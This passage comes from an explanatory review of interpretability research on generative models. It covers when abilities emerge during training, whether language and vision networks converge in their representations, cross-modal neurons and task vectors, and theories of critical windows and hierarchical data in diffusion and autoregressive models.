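These experiments all describe something as emerging, but they measure different things.

| Experiment | What appears | When | Intervention |
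|---|---|---|---|
| Okawa and colleagues | Correct pictures of new combinations | Around epochs 20 and 40 | None |
| Park and colleagues | An ability to draw a new combination | About 6,000 steps, or 8,000 and later with ordinary prompts | Changes to the prompt and its internal vector |
| Lubana and colleagues | Sentences that obey a rule | About 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps | None |
| Wu and colleagues, text only | Attention heads that the model uses | Gradually, up to 20,000 steps | Zeroing the heads |

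The timing can differ between the levels even in one network. Park and colleagues' models could draw small blue circles thousands of steps before an ordinary prompt produced them, so a jump in the score is weak evidence of when the ability formed. Components also form at different rates, since aggregate heads accumulated over many thousands of steps, whereas induction heads form abruptly. There may therefore be no general answer to whether language models acquire abilities suddenly, and each claim needs to specify whether it is about the score, the ability or a component.

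The evidence on components comes only from language models. The image experiments control the data just as well, but they evaluate finished pictures or intervene on the prompt. The diffusion transformer that learned spatial relations would be a good model for filling this gap, since Wang, Fan and Pan identified the head that marks where an object belongs. Removing that head at successive checkpoints would show whether it forms before objects start to appear in the right places.

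### What toy data leave open

Okawa and colleagues compare their approach to the use of mice in medicine, and warn that their results do not transfer directly to large models. One reason is that they chose the concepts in advance and made them independent, whereas real concepts often depend on each other or form hierarchies. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) addresses part of this problem by training diffusion models on data from artificial grammars, in which large structures consist of smaller ones. The models learned deeper rules as training went on, and they generalised before they began to memorise training examples.

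A large model also learns many things at different times. Even if it learned each one suddenly, the total loss could still fall smoothly because the separate drops would average out. Smooth loss curves in large models are therefore compatible with the sudden stages that Lubana and colleagues observed, but they are not evidence for them. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for the shared structures behind such stages in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, but leave that test to future work.

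*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) has since followed features through Pythia's training, though without testing the percolation theory. It used crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn one dictionary for several checkpoints, so the same feature can be present in some checkpoints and absent from others. Early in training, many features responded to particular tokens. Later, these faded and features for more abstract grammatical categories, such as nouns derived from verbs, grew stronger. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

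## Measuring whether language and vision networks converge

Researchers can also compare whole language and vision networks without first identifying a head or feature in either. The best-known claim based on such comparisons comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one learns from text and another from images, and that the networks are heading towards a single statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

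Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether items with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. Comparing the activations directly is hard because the vectors in two networks usually differ in length and their dimensions have no common meaning.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour alignment:

1. Take n pictures with captions. Give the pictures to the vision network and the captions to the language network, and record one vector for each item.
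2. For each item, list the k pictures closest to its picture and, separately, the k captions closest to its caption.
3. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by k. Average the result over all items.

Suppose k, the number of closest items compared, is 3. The closest pictures to picture 1 are numbers 4, 7 and 9, and the closest captions to caption 1 are numbers 4, 9 and 12. The lists share two items, so the score is 2/3. The order within each list doesn't matter. With n picture-caption pairs, two unrelated networks would score k / (n − 1) on average.

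Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and lists of each item's ten nearest neighbours, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. They compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the vision networks. But the scores reached only 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

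The language models in this comparison (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) all generate text, but the vision networks were encoders, which turn a picture into vectors. They were image classifiers, CLIP, DINOv2 and masked autoencoders, with no GANs or diffusion models. Masked autoencoders come closest to generators, since they learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The original evidence therefore applies to image generators only indirectly.

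### Correcting for network size

Large networks can look more similar simply because they are large. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways this happens.

One problem affects measures that use the similarities between all pairs of items, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). To get a high CKA score, two networks must agree even on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. For two unrelated networks, the score rises with the ratio of dimensions to items, which reached 8 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated. The chance level of mutual nearest-neighbour alignment doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

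The other comes from keeping only the best pair of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each form 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each form 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and then repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of layers. They do this many times and find the score τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled versions exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

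max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score. An original score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of networks. CKA correlated at 0.86 with language model capability before the correction, but only at 0.45 afterwards. For mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, also find a mismatch between claim and evidence. In their ranking of kinds of agreement by strength, the original hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind, while neighbour overlap is among the weakest.

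### Searching millions of pictures

Even the weaker claim depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match may not be very close, so both networks may pair one car with another only because the collection has few cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. When they compared lists of the ten nearest neighbours, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million.

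A larger collection allows finer distinctions. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, the vision network can then find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different items.

The chance level also falls as the collection grows, but this accounts for at most about 0.01 of the drop. Pairs of networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was also stable when the lists always contained 1 per cent of the collection. The original lists of ten among 1,024 items also contained about 1 per cent, so the original result mainly measured agreement on broad categories.

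Koepke and colleagues then tested whether stronger language models still agree more with vision networks. With a million items, the trend disappeared for lists of ten but returned for lists of 1 per cent of the items. They also evaluated 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict newer models' alignment from their scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued, explaining 30 and 49 per cent of the variance.

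Captions might limit the agreement because they leave out so much of a picture. To check this, Koepke and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Longer descriptions increased the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. They compared this agreement with that between two vision networks, which serves as a ceiling.

| What the measure compares | Agreement between vision and language, as a share of the ceiling |
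|---|---|
| Main directions of variation (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Ranking of all distances between pictures | 51–58% |
| Ranking of distances within one class, such as one breed of dog | 77–85% |

They conclude that the two kinds of network share coarse structure but organise the details differently. The large gap between the CKA and the full ranking supports this, but the within-class figure fits less well. When they compared only class averages, agreement was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision networks. By this measure, the networks agree about as well within classes as between them.

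### Clearer captions and more baselines

The captions from Wikipedia are short and often describe little of what is visible. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the link between alignment and capability is stronger when captions are more informative. It compares the accuracy of 21 generative language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with their alignment to the vision network DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after another model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

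This qualifies Koepke and colleagues' findings but doesn't overturn them. The 21 models include older ones, such as BLOOMZ, so the overall correlation can be positive even if the newest models have levelled off. Using the better captions to extrapolate from old models to new ones would be a more direct test. The study also used lists of ten among 1,024 items, so it measured coarse agreement.

Its baselines include untrained networks, pairs of networks of the same kind, and models trained explicitly to match pictures with text. On two sets of clear captions, separately trained vision and language networks scored above 0.3. They scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from matched pictures and captions, but lower than Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model of that type. Pairs of networks of the same kind scored about 0.5.

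The result for CLIP is less surprising given that its training rewards it for matching a picture with its own caption, not for giving both the same neighbours. For language, the comparison used embedding models, which developers adapt to represent whole texts as vectors, rather than ordinary text generators.

### The case for shared meaning

The remaining agreement does seem to depend on what the pictures and captions are about. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used DINOv2 and several language models to test how well a linear formula could predict one network's vectors from the other's. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on items not used to fit the formula. Prediction was poor in the early layers and best in the middle and late ones.

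They then altered the pictures. Converting them to greyscale or rotating them by 15 degrees did not notably worsen prediction. Removing the background made prediction worse, and removing the foreground objects made it worse still. Scrambling the words in the captions also lowered the correlation, but only when they predicted language vectors from vision vectors. This result is harder to interpret because scrambled text may produce unusual activations that would be hard to predict from anything.

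He and colleagues also used prompts that each came with two generated pictures, one of which people had preferred. The preferred pictures aligned better with the prompts, which the researchers take as evidence that the networks share fine distinctions of meaning. Another possible explanation is that people dislike malformed pictures, which may also produce unusual vectors in the vision network.

Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same picture improved the alignment, though using more than about ten captions added little. The improvement disappeared when He and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions, so averaging alone did not raise the score. Averaging probably removes details of wording that have no counterpart in the picture.

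These results are compatible with the low neighbour scores in large collections. A linear formula can pick out the part of a vector that the two networks share and ignore the rest, but the rest also affects which items are neighbours. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) used a stricter method, allowing only rotations and reflections, which leave every distance within a network unchanged. After this adjustment, separately trained networks could score how well a picture matched a caption. Their scores followed human judgements closely and came near those of models trained on matched pairs. The shared structure is therefore good enough for some practical uses, but it falls well short of a common representation.

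### Identical geometry with different mechanisms

Even perfect agreement on distances would not show that two networks work the same way. Suppose networks A and B each use two units to represent four objects. Network A uses one unit for colour and one for shape. Network B has the same arrangement of points, rotated by 45 degrees.

| Object | Network A | Network B | Network B with its first unit at zero |
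|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (0, −1.4) | (0, −1.4) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1.4) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−1.4, 0) | (0, 0) |

All the distances are the same in both networks (apart from rounding), so every measure described above would treat them as identical. But ablating the first unit, by setting it to zero, would reveal a difference. Network A loses colour and keeps shape. Network B can no longer distinguish a red square from a blue circle, but can still distinguish the other two objects.

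Distances also don't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose pictures of dogs form a cluster in a vision network, and texts about dogs form one in a language network. Many of the pictures show parks, and many of the texts mention them. The clusters might represent dogs, or anything that is either a dog or a park, and similarity scores over such data don't show which. The paper suggests that a better test would look at how a network uses the representation in a task.

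A low alignment score also doesn't show that two networks use different mechanisms. Koepke and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not align.

### Neurons with matching activity

Some researchers compare individual neurons instead of whole representation spaces, which at least gives them specific units to test by ablation. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) introduced this approach for image networks. The researchers gave 1,600 pictures from a GAN to networks trained for other purposes, such as classification, and compared where in each picture the units were active. Two units matched if each was among the other's five closest counterparts. Matches occurred across several networks, and the researchers used them to find inputs that make the GAN reproduce a given picture, even a sketch or a cartoon.

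This directly links an image generator to image encoders, which the comparisons of language and vision networks do not do. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended this approach to diffusion transformers and language models. For vision, they generated 50,000 pictures with a diffusion transformer and compared its neurons with those of encoders such as DINOv2. For language, they ran two models on the same 10 million tokens. They counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron.

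In both cases, larger networks had more matching neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The number of matches followed

number of matches = c · x^α

where x is the number of neurons, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α at 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has four times as many matches, so their share falls to 40 per cent of what it was. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size.

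Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by superposition. A neuron devoted mostly to one important feature is likely to have a counterpart in another network, but neurons that mix several features can mix them differently in each network, and larger networks add many of these mixed neurons. Consistent with this, the matching neurons also became more selective as the networks grew.

The researchers matched language models only with language models and vision networks only with vision networks, so the similar exponents are not evidence that language and vision networks converge. Their method needs activations at corresponding positions, and the words of a caption don't map to fixed locations in a picture. The matches are also correlations, so a diffusion transformer may have the same neuron as DINOv2 without depending on it to draw the object. The church GAN, by contrast, did depend on its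 tree units to draw trees.

### Reading image tokens as words

Inside a vision-language model, image and text vectors pass through the same layers, so researchers can compare them directly. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) connected three language models to three image encoders, including DINOv2. They trained only the small network that links the encoder to the language model. Then they tried to read each image token, the vector for one patch of the picture, as a word.

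Earlier methods compared an image token with a fixed list of word vectors, taken from either the model's input layer or its output layer. LatentLens compares it with words in context:

1. Run the language model on about three million short descriptions of pictures, and store the activations for words in these sentences at eight different layers.
2. Find the stored activations most similar to the image token.
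3. Use the matching words as its description. For a patch showing a tall building, one match was "stories", from a sentence about a building with many stories.

An image token counted as readable if a separate model judged that any of its five best words fitted the patch or the rest of the picture. On average across 15 vision-language models, including six existing ones, 68 per cent of image tokens were readable, compared with 32 per cent for the input-layer method and 24 per cent for the output-layer method. The share ranged from 86 per cent in one existing model to about a third in two others.

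Image tokens entering the language model resembled text activations from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, more than those from the first layer. The linking network therefore seems to produce something closer to the meaning of a phrase than to a single word. This fits the finding that the representations of separately trained networks are most similar beyond the early layers.

The LatentLens result is harder to reconcile with the evidence from LLaVA-NeXT that features shared by text and images become common only in deeper layers. But the two methods measure different things. LatentLens always returns the closest available words, even if they are not very close, whereas a shared feature has to respond strongly to both text and images. Krojer and colleagues also report that the similarity of the LatentLens matches typically increases with depth.

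The linking network was trained on captions, so it could have done much of the translation itself. Krojer and colleagues found similar results when they replaced it with a single linear layer, which can do less of the translation. Tokens from DINOv2 were also readable, although that encoder was trained without text. But the researchers did not test whether the readable content affects the language model's output, so the model may not use it in the way the words suggest.

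### Moving a task from text to images

The most direct evidence of sharing comes from moving an activation from a run on one kind of input to a run on the other. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) did this with task vectors, which are activations that encode what the model has inferred about its task, separately from the particular question.

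Suppose a model reads a few text examples that pair countries with their capitals, and a researcher records the activation that represents this task. The researcher then gives the model a picture of a flag, with no examples or instructions, and inserts the recorded activation. If the model names the country's capital, the activation recorded from text also works for images.

Luo and colleagues report that such transfers worked across a range of tasks and models. Inserting the single vector worked better than giving the model the full text examples with the picture. They could also derive the vector from an instruction instead of examples. The transferred activation changes the answer as predicted, which is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar distances are.

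However, it concerns sharing within one network. Luo and colleagues also transferred task vectors from a language model to a vision-language model that had inherited the language model's weights. The transfer shows that a representation can survive training on images, but not that two networks arrived at it independently.

Testing the stronger claim would require a text generator and an image generator with no common origin. The image generator would also need to lack a text encoder, which could link words to pictures by itself. A GAN trained only on photographs would meet this requirement. Researchers could fit a linear map between the two generators' activations and use it to transfer a direction, such as the one for "wooden", from the text generator to the image generator. They could then check whether applying that direction turns a pictured table to wood more often than applying a random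 one.

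## Theories of why the same structure appears

When two generators develop similar internal structure without sharing data or weights, the cause could be the data, the training pressures or the architecture. Most theoretical work addresses only one family of generators. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a theory that covers both autoregressive language models and diffusion models. It explains why a property of the output, such as whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, often becomes fixed within a few steps of generation, called a critical window.

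### Generation as the undoing of a corruption

The theory starts from a process that gradually destroys a finished sample. For diffusion models, this process adds noise or masks words. For an autoregressive model, it erases the text one token at a time from the right, so writing the next token undoes one erasure. The theory mainly requires that each stage depend only on the stage before it, so the process can only lose information about the sample. The theory does not apply to GANs, which produce an image in one pass.

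To find out when a property becomes fixed, a researcher can corrupt a finished sample and let the model restore it:

1. Take a sample with the property, such as a story about a cat.
2. Corrupt it to some level, for example by deleting the last half.
3. Have the model complete it many times.
4. Count how many of the new versions have the property.

When a model regenerates slightly corrupted outputs that had a given property, nearly all of the new outputs have it too. After complete corruption, the property is only as common as in the model's ordinary output. The critical window is the range of corruption between these extremes.

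A simple image generator shows why this range can be narrow. Suppose each "picture" is a single number drawn from one of two equally likely bell curves, centred at 20 and −20, each with a variance of 1. Corruption to level t multiplies the number by e⁻ᵗ and adds enough noise to keep each curve's variance at 1, so the centres move to 20e⁻ᵗ and −20e⁻ᵗ. The best way to guess which curve a corrupted number came from is to look at its sign.

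| Corruption level t | Centres | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.4 | 100% |
| 2 | ±2.7 | 99.7% |
| 3 | ±1.0 | 84% |
| 4 | ±0.37 | 64% |
| 5 | ±0.13 | 55% |

The curves merge when their centres are about one standard deviation from zero, at t = ln 20 ≈ 3. Generation runs from high t to low, so the number's sign becomes fixed around t = 3, and the remaining steps only refine its value. If the centres were at ±200, the same percentages would occur at t values 2.3 higher, so the window would move without getting wider. Li and colleagues prove that this also holds in higher dimensions. For Gaussians centred at μ and −μ, the window lies near the logarithm of the length of μ, and its width does not depend on the number of dimensions.

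In text, the evidence arrives one word at a time. Suppose two kinds of story are equally likely, and at certain points a particular word has a probability of 0.9 in one kind and 0.1 in the other. After the word occurs once, the probability of the first kind is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. After it occurs twice, the probability is 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.988. Two occurrences can therefore be enough to identify the kind of story, however long the text is. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, reaching 0.988 would take 22 occurrences in a row. In a similar model of solving a maths problem step by step, Li and colleagues show that the width of the window depends on how much the two kinds of solution differ, not on the length of the text.

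### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares a group of outputs with a larger group that contains it, such as brown cats and all cats. It uses the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose that two conditions hold at some level of corruption:

- corrupted brown cats differ from corrupted cats in general by at most ε;
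- corrupted cats differ from everything else, equally corrupted, by at least 1 − ε².

If the model then restores the corrupted brown cats, the results differ from cats in general by at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the share of outputs that are not cats divided by the share that are. At this level, the model is committed to a cat but not yet to its colour.

If ε = 0.05 and half of all outputs are cats, the bound is 0.085. If only 1% of outputs are cats, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the difference. For rare properties, the theorem is informative only when the groups are much more clearly separated.

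The theorem assumes that the outputs form a mixture of groups, which the researcher can define freely, and that the corruption works the same way on every group. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) presented an earlier theory, for diffusion models only, that required each component of the mixture to be strongly log-concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian. Its error bound also grew with the number of dimensions. The newer proof is simpler and relies mainly on the fact that further processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

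The theorem does not guarantee that a suitable level of corruption exists or that the window is short. Li and colleagues show separately that both conditions hold for particular kinds of data. The theory therefore explains critical windows where groups of outputs become distinguishable quickly, but it does not predict a critical window for every property.

Both theories also cover sequences of decisions, such as choosing an animal, then a cat, then a brown cat. In an autoregressive model, the number of successive decisions can grow with the length of the text. In a mixture of Gaussians with random centres, that number stays constant as the number of dimensions grows, because noise shrinks all distances together. Li and colleagues speculate that autoregressive models may therefore be able to learn more complex hierarchies of features.

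### Tests on language models

Since others had already observed critical windows in diffusion models, Li and colleagues ran their experiments on language models. They first had Llama 3.1 8B fill five blanks in a fixed format, with two options for each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They then cut off the output at different points and had the model complete it again. The probability of getting the same answers jumped exactly where the theory predicted, at the words that revealed each answer. This result is weak evidence for the theory, because an autoregressive model can't change a word it has already written.

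The more informative experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The researchers took 400 questions from each benchmark, cut each solution off at a series of points and generated 100 new endings from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one point to the next. The table shows the results for MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

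| Model | Solutions with a critical window | How much less accurate these solutions were |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% | 41 points |
| Phi-3 7B | 30.2% | 36 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.6% | 46 points |

Solutions with critical windows were less accurate for every model on every benchmark, by between 3 and 73 percentage points. If a question is so easy that the model always gives the same correct answer, the probability of that answer is close to 1 from the start and cannot jump. Windows can therefore occur only on questions where the model's answer varies. These questions tend to be harder, so the lower accuracy does not show that windows cause mistakes. Comparing solutions to the same question would help separate the effect of windows from the effect of difficulty.

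The experiment shows that sudden commitments are common in language models, but it doesn't test the theorem's bound. Testing the bound would require estimating the distance between whole distributions of partial texts, which usually takes a very large number of samples. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar gap for image generators, where existing theories offered no way to measure commitment to a class directly. It proposes a measure based on entropy.

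### Discrete data and other kinds of corruption

A calculation for discrete data gives nearly the same timing as the bell curves. Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, studied strings of +1s and −1s from two classes, with corruption that flips entries at random. The class becomes fixed at about step

t = ln Λ / 2β

where β is the amount of noise added per step and Λ measures how strongly the entries vary together (it is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, without the diagonal). If Λ is 400 and β is 0.01, this is step 300. The total noise added by then is 300 × 0.01 = 3, which matches ln 20 in the first example because 400 is 20². The predictions agreed with simulations and with a diffusion model trained on black-and-white handwritten digits, which are discrete data but not language.

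Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* that the kind of corruption affects the width of the critical window, the range of noise levels in which the output is decided. Their proof covers one artificial family of data, in which each dataset is a long list of random d-bit strings and the generator has to produce one of them. With masking, the window's share of the full range of noise levels shrinks roughly as 1/d. With Gaussian noise or random replacement of bits, it shrinks only as 1/√d. For strings of 10,000 bits, ignoring constants and logarithms, the window takes up 0.01 per cent of the range with masking and 1 per cent with the other two. How suddenly the output is decided therefore depends on the kind of corruption as well as the data. Chen and Wang describe autoregressive generation as the reversal of right-to-left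 erasure, but they do not include it in this comparison.

### Hierarchy in the data

Networks trained on text and on images might behave similarly because both kinds of data are built from parts within parts. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) studies this idea with an artificial grammar. A class label expands into a few symbols, each of these expands into a few more, and so on down to the visible data. Every symbol has several possible expansions, and no two symbols share an expansion.

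Suppose each of 32 symbols can expand into any of 8 pairs. Only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are then allowed, a share f of 0.25. Because most pairs are forbidden, neighbouring symbols help to correct a corrupted one. If s is the number of symbols in an expansion (here 2), the theory predicts a sharp noise threshold when s × f is below 1. Below this threshold the class can be recovered, and above it the corrupted data contain almost no information about the class. With 20 pairs per symbol, s × f is 1.25, and in a deep hierarchy even slight noise makes the class unrecoverable.

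The theory also predicts that small parts change smoothly and can remain after the class changes. To test this, Sclocchi and colleagues added noise to photographs, had a diffusion model restore them, and compared the original and new pictures using the layers of an image classifier. At about half the full noising time, the similarity in the classifier's output dropped sharply, while the similarity in its early layers changed gradually. Beyond that point, the pictures were most similar in the early layers. In one example, a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights. They report that a mixture of Gaussians cannot reproduce this pattern, so the pattern distinguishes hierarchical data from data that merely fall into groups.

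Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, extended the test to text. If restoration changes something high in the hierarchy, many visible parts should change together. They measured this with

χ = (sum of the correlations between all pairs of changes) / (sum of the correlations of each change with itself)

If four words change independently, χ is 1. If they always change in two separate pairs, χ is 2, and if all four always change together, χ is 4. The theory predicts that χ peaks at the noise level where the class is lost.

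In a masked diffusion model restoring Wikipedia text, correlated changes peaked when about 60 per cent of the words were masked, and extended over 7 to 8 tokens. In a diffusion model for photographs, they peaked at 60 to 70 per cent of the full noising time. As a control, the researchers analysed random fields whose values are correlated over distance but have no hierarchy. The range of the correlated changes in these fields kept growing until the end rather than peaking in the middle. Correlation between neighbouring parts is therefore not enough to explain the results.

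The evidence from text is stronger than that from images because the text experiment compared words directly. For images, the researchers represented each patch by a vector from the last layer of CLIP, which also contains information about the rest of the picture. A change of subject could therefore alter many patch vectors at once even if the patches themselves changed separately. The text model is a transformer and the image model is a U-Net, so a shared architecture is unlikely to explain both peaks. Both are diffusion models, so it remains unclear whether autoregressive models behave the same way.

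*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent theory that requires only a common cause, not a full hierarchy. In a set of pictures of zebras and leopards, for example, stripes in one corner make stripes in the opposite corner more likely because both come from the same animal. If the class explains part of the dependence between distant regions in this way, a generator needs distant context only while the class is becoming fixed.

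The assumption fails for some properties. If a picture contains exactly three birds, finding two in the left half means the third is in the right half, so knowing the total makes distant regions more dependent on each other. The proof applies to both autoregressive and diffusion models, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on diffusion models.

### Compression and architecture as causes

Compression gives a more general reason for a network to develop internal variables. A model that assigns probability p to the next word can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a shorter encoding. In the example of the two stories, a model that does not distinguish them predicts the telltale word with probability 0.5 and needs one bit each time. A model with a variable for the kind of story needs about 0.47 bits on average. Training therefore favors such a variable, as Radford and colleagues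 suggested for their sentiment unit.

This explains why a network would track sentiment or subject matter, but not why it would store them in a compact or reusable form. A short encoding of the data does not require a simple network. The trained skull network studied by Kumar and colleagues has scattered parts, which is evidence against a strong general pressure towards simple internal structure. Limited space can cause a different kind of compression, such as the superposition that Elhage and colleagues found in toy networks.

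Architecture is the best-supported cause of some individual structures. Attention sinks, for example, nearly disappeared when researchers added a gate to each attention head. Shared architecture is a weaker explanation for similar structures in different kinds of network, such as object units in convolutional GANs and topic neurons in transformers.

Each explanation makes a prediction that the other two do not:

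| Proposed cause | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy in the data | Remove the hierarchy but keep the correlations between neighbouring parts | Changes no longer peak together at an intermediate noise level |
| Pressure to compress | Reduce the size of the layers but keep the data and type of architecture | More features share dimensions, and the least useful ones disappear |
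| Architecture | Replace one component but keep the data | The structure weakens or takes another form, while predictions stay about as good |

These causes can also work together. For the artificial grammar, the best possible denoiser passes information up the hierarchy from the visible symbols to the class, then back down. Sclocchi and colleagues note that the two halves of a U-Net and the skip connections between them have a similar structure. The data would then determine which computation is useful, and the architecture would make it easier to learn. Sclocchi and colleagues cite a proof that U-Nets can approximate this procedure efficiently, but leave open whether trained U-Nets do so.

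### When a property becomes fixed, and which component fixes it

The theorem about critical windows depends only on the distribution of outputs and the corruption process. A transformer and a U-Net that generate exactly the same distribution by the same process therefore have the same critical windows, even if their internals have nothing in common. This means the theory cannot be used to identify which head, unit or layer decides a property. For example, Stable Diffusion represents depth early in generation, which fits the idea that layout becomes fixed early, but researchers needed probes and interventions to find where in the network depth is represented.

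In *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of generations through DiT-XL/2, which has 28 layers, and compared their activations near the time when the two outputs became committed. The differences between runs along the main directions of variation separated sharply from those along minor directions only in about the last five layers. The researchers call this an intrinsic property of the architecture, but they observed it in a pretrained network, so training could equally be responsible. A difference that is visible in late layers may also have originated earlier.

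In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) restricted each image position to attending only to nearby positions and measured how much the network's denoising output changed. In a separate test, they removed the class label or prompt and measured the change again. In both DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3, the two effects were largest at about the same noise levels. This suggests that long-range attention is important when the network uses information about the subject, but it identifies a kind of computation rather than a particular attention head.

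The timing is less consistent in DiT-XL when measured by adding noise to a picture and restoring it. On a scale from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean picture, the class becomes fixed at about 0.5, but the effects of attention and the label are largest at about 0.2, later in generation. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as inefficiency: the network uses the label and distant context at a stage when it no longer needs them. The scale of the denoising output may also vary with the noise level, so the largest change may not mark the most important moment. In Stable Diffusion 3, both kinds of measurement place the window close to pure noise.
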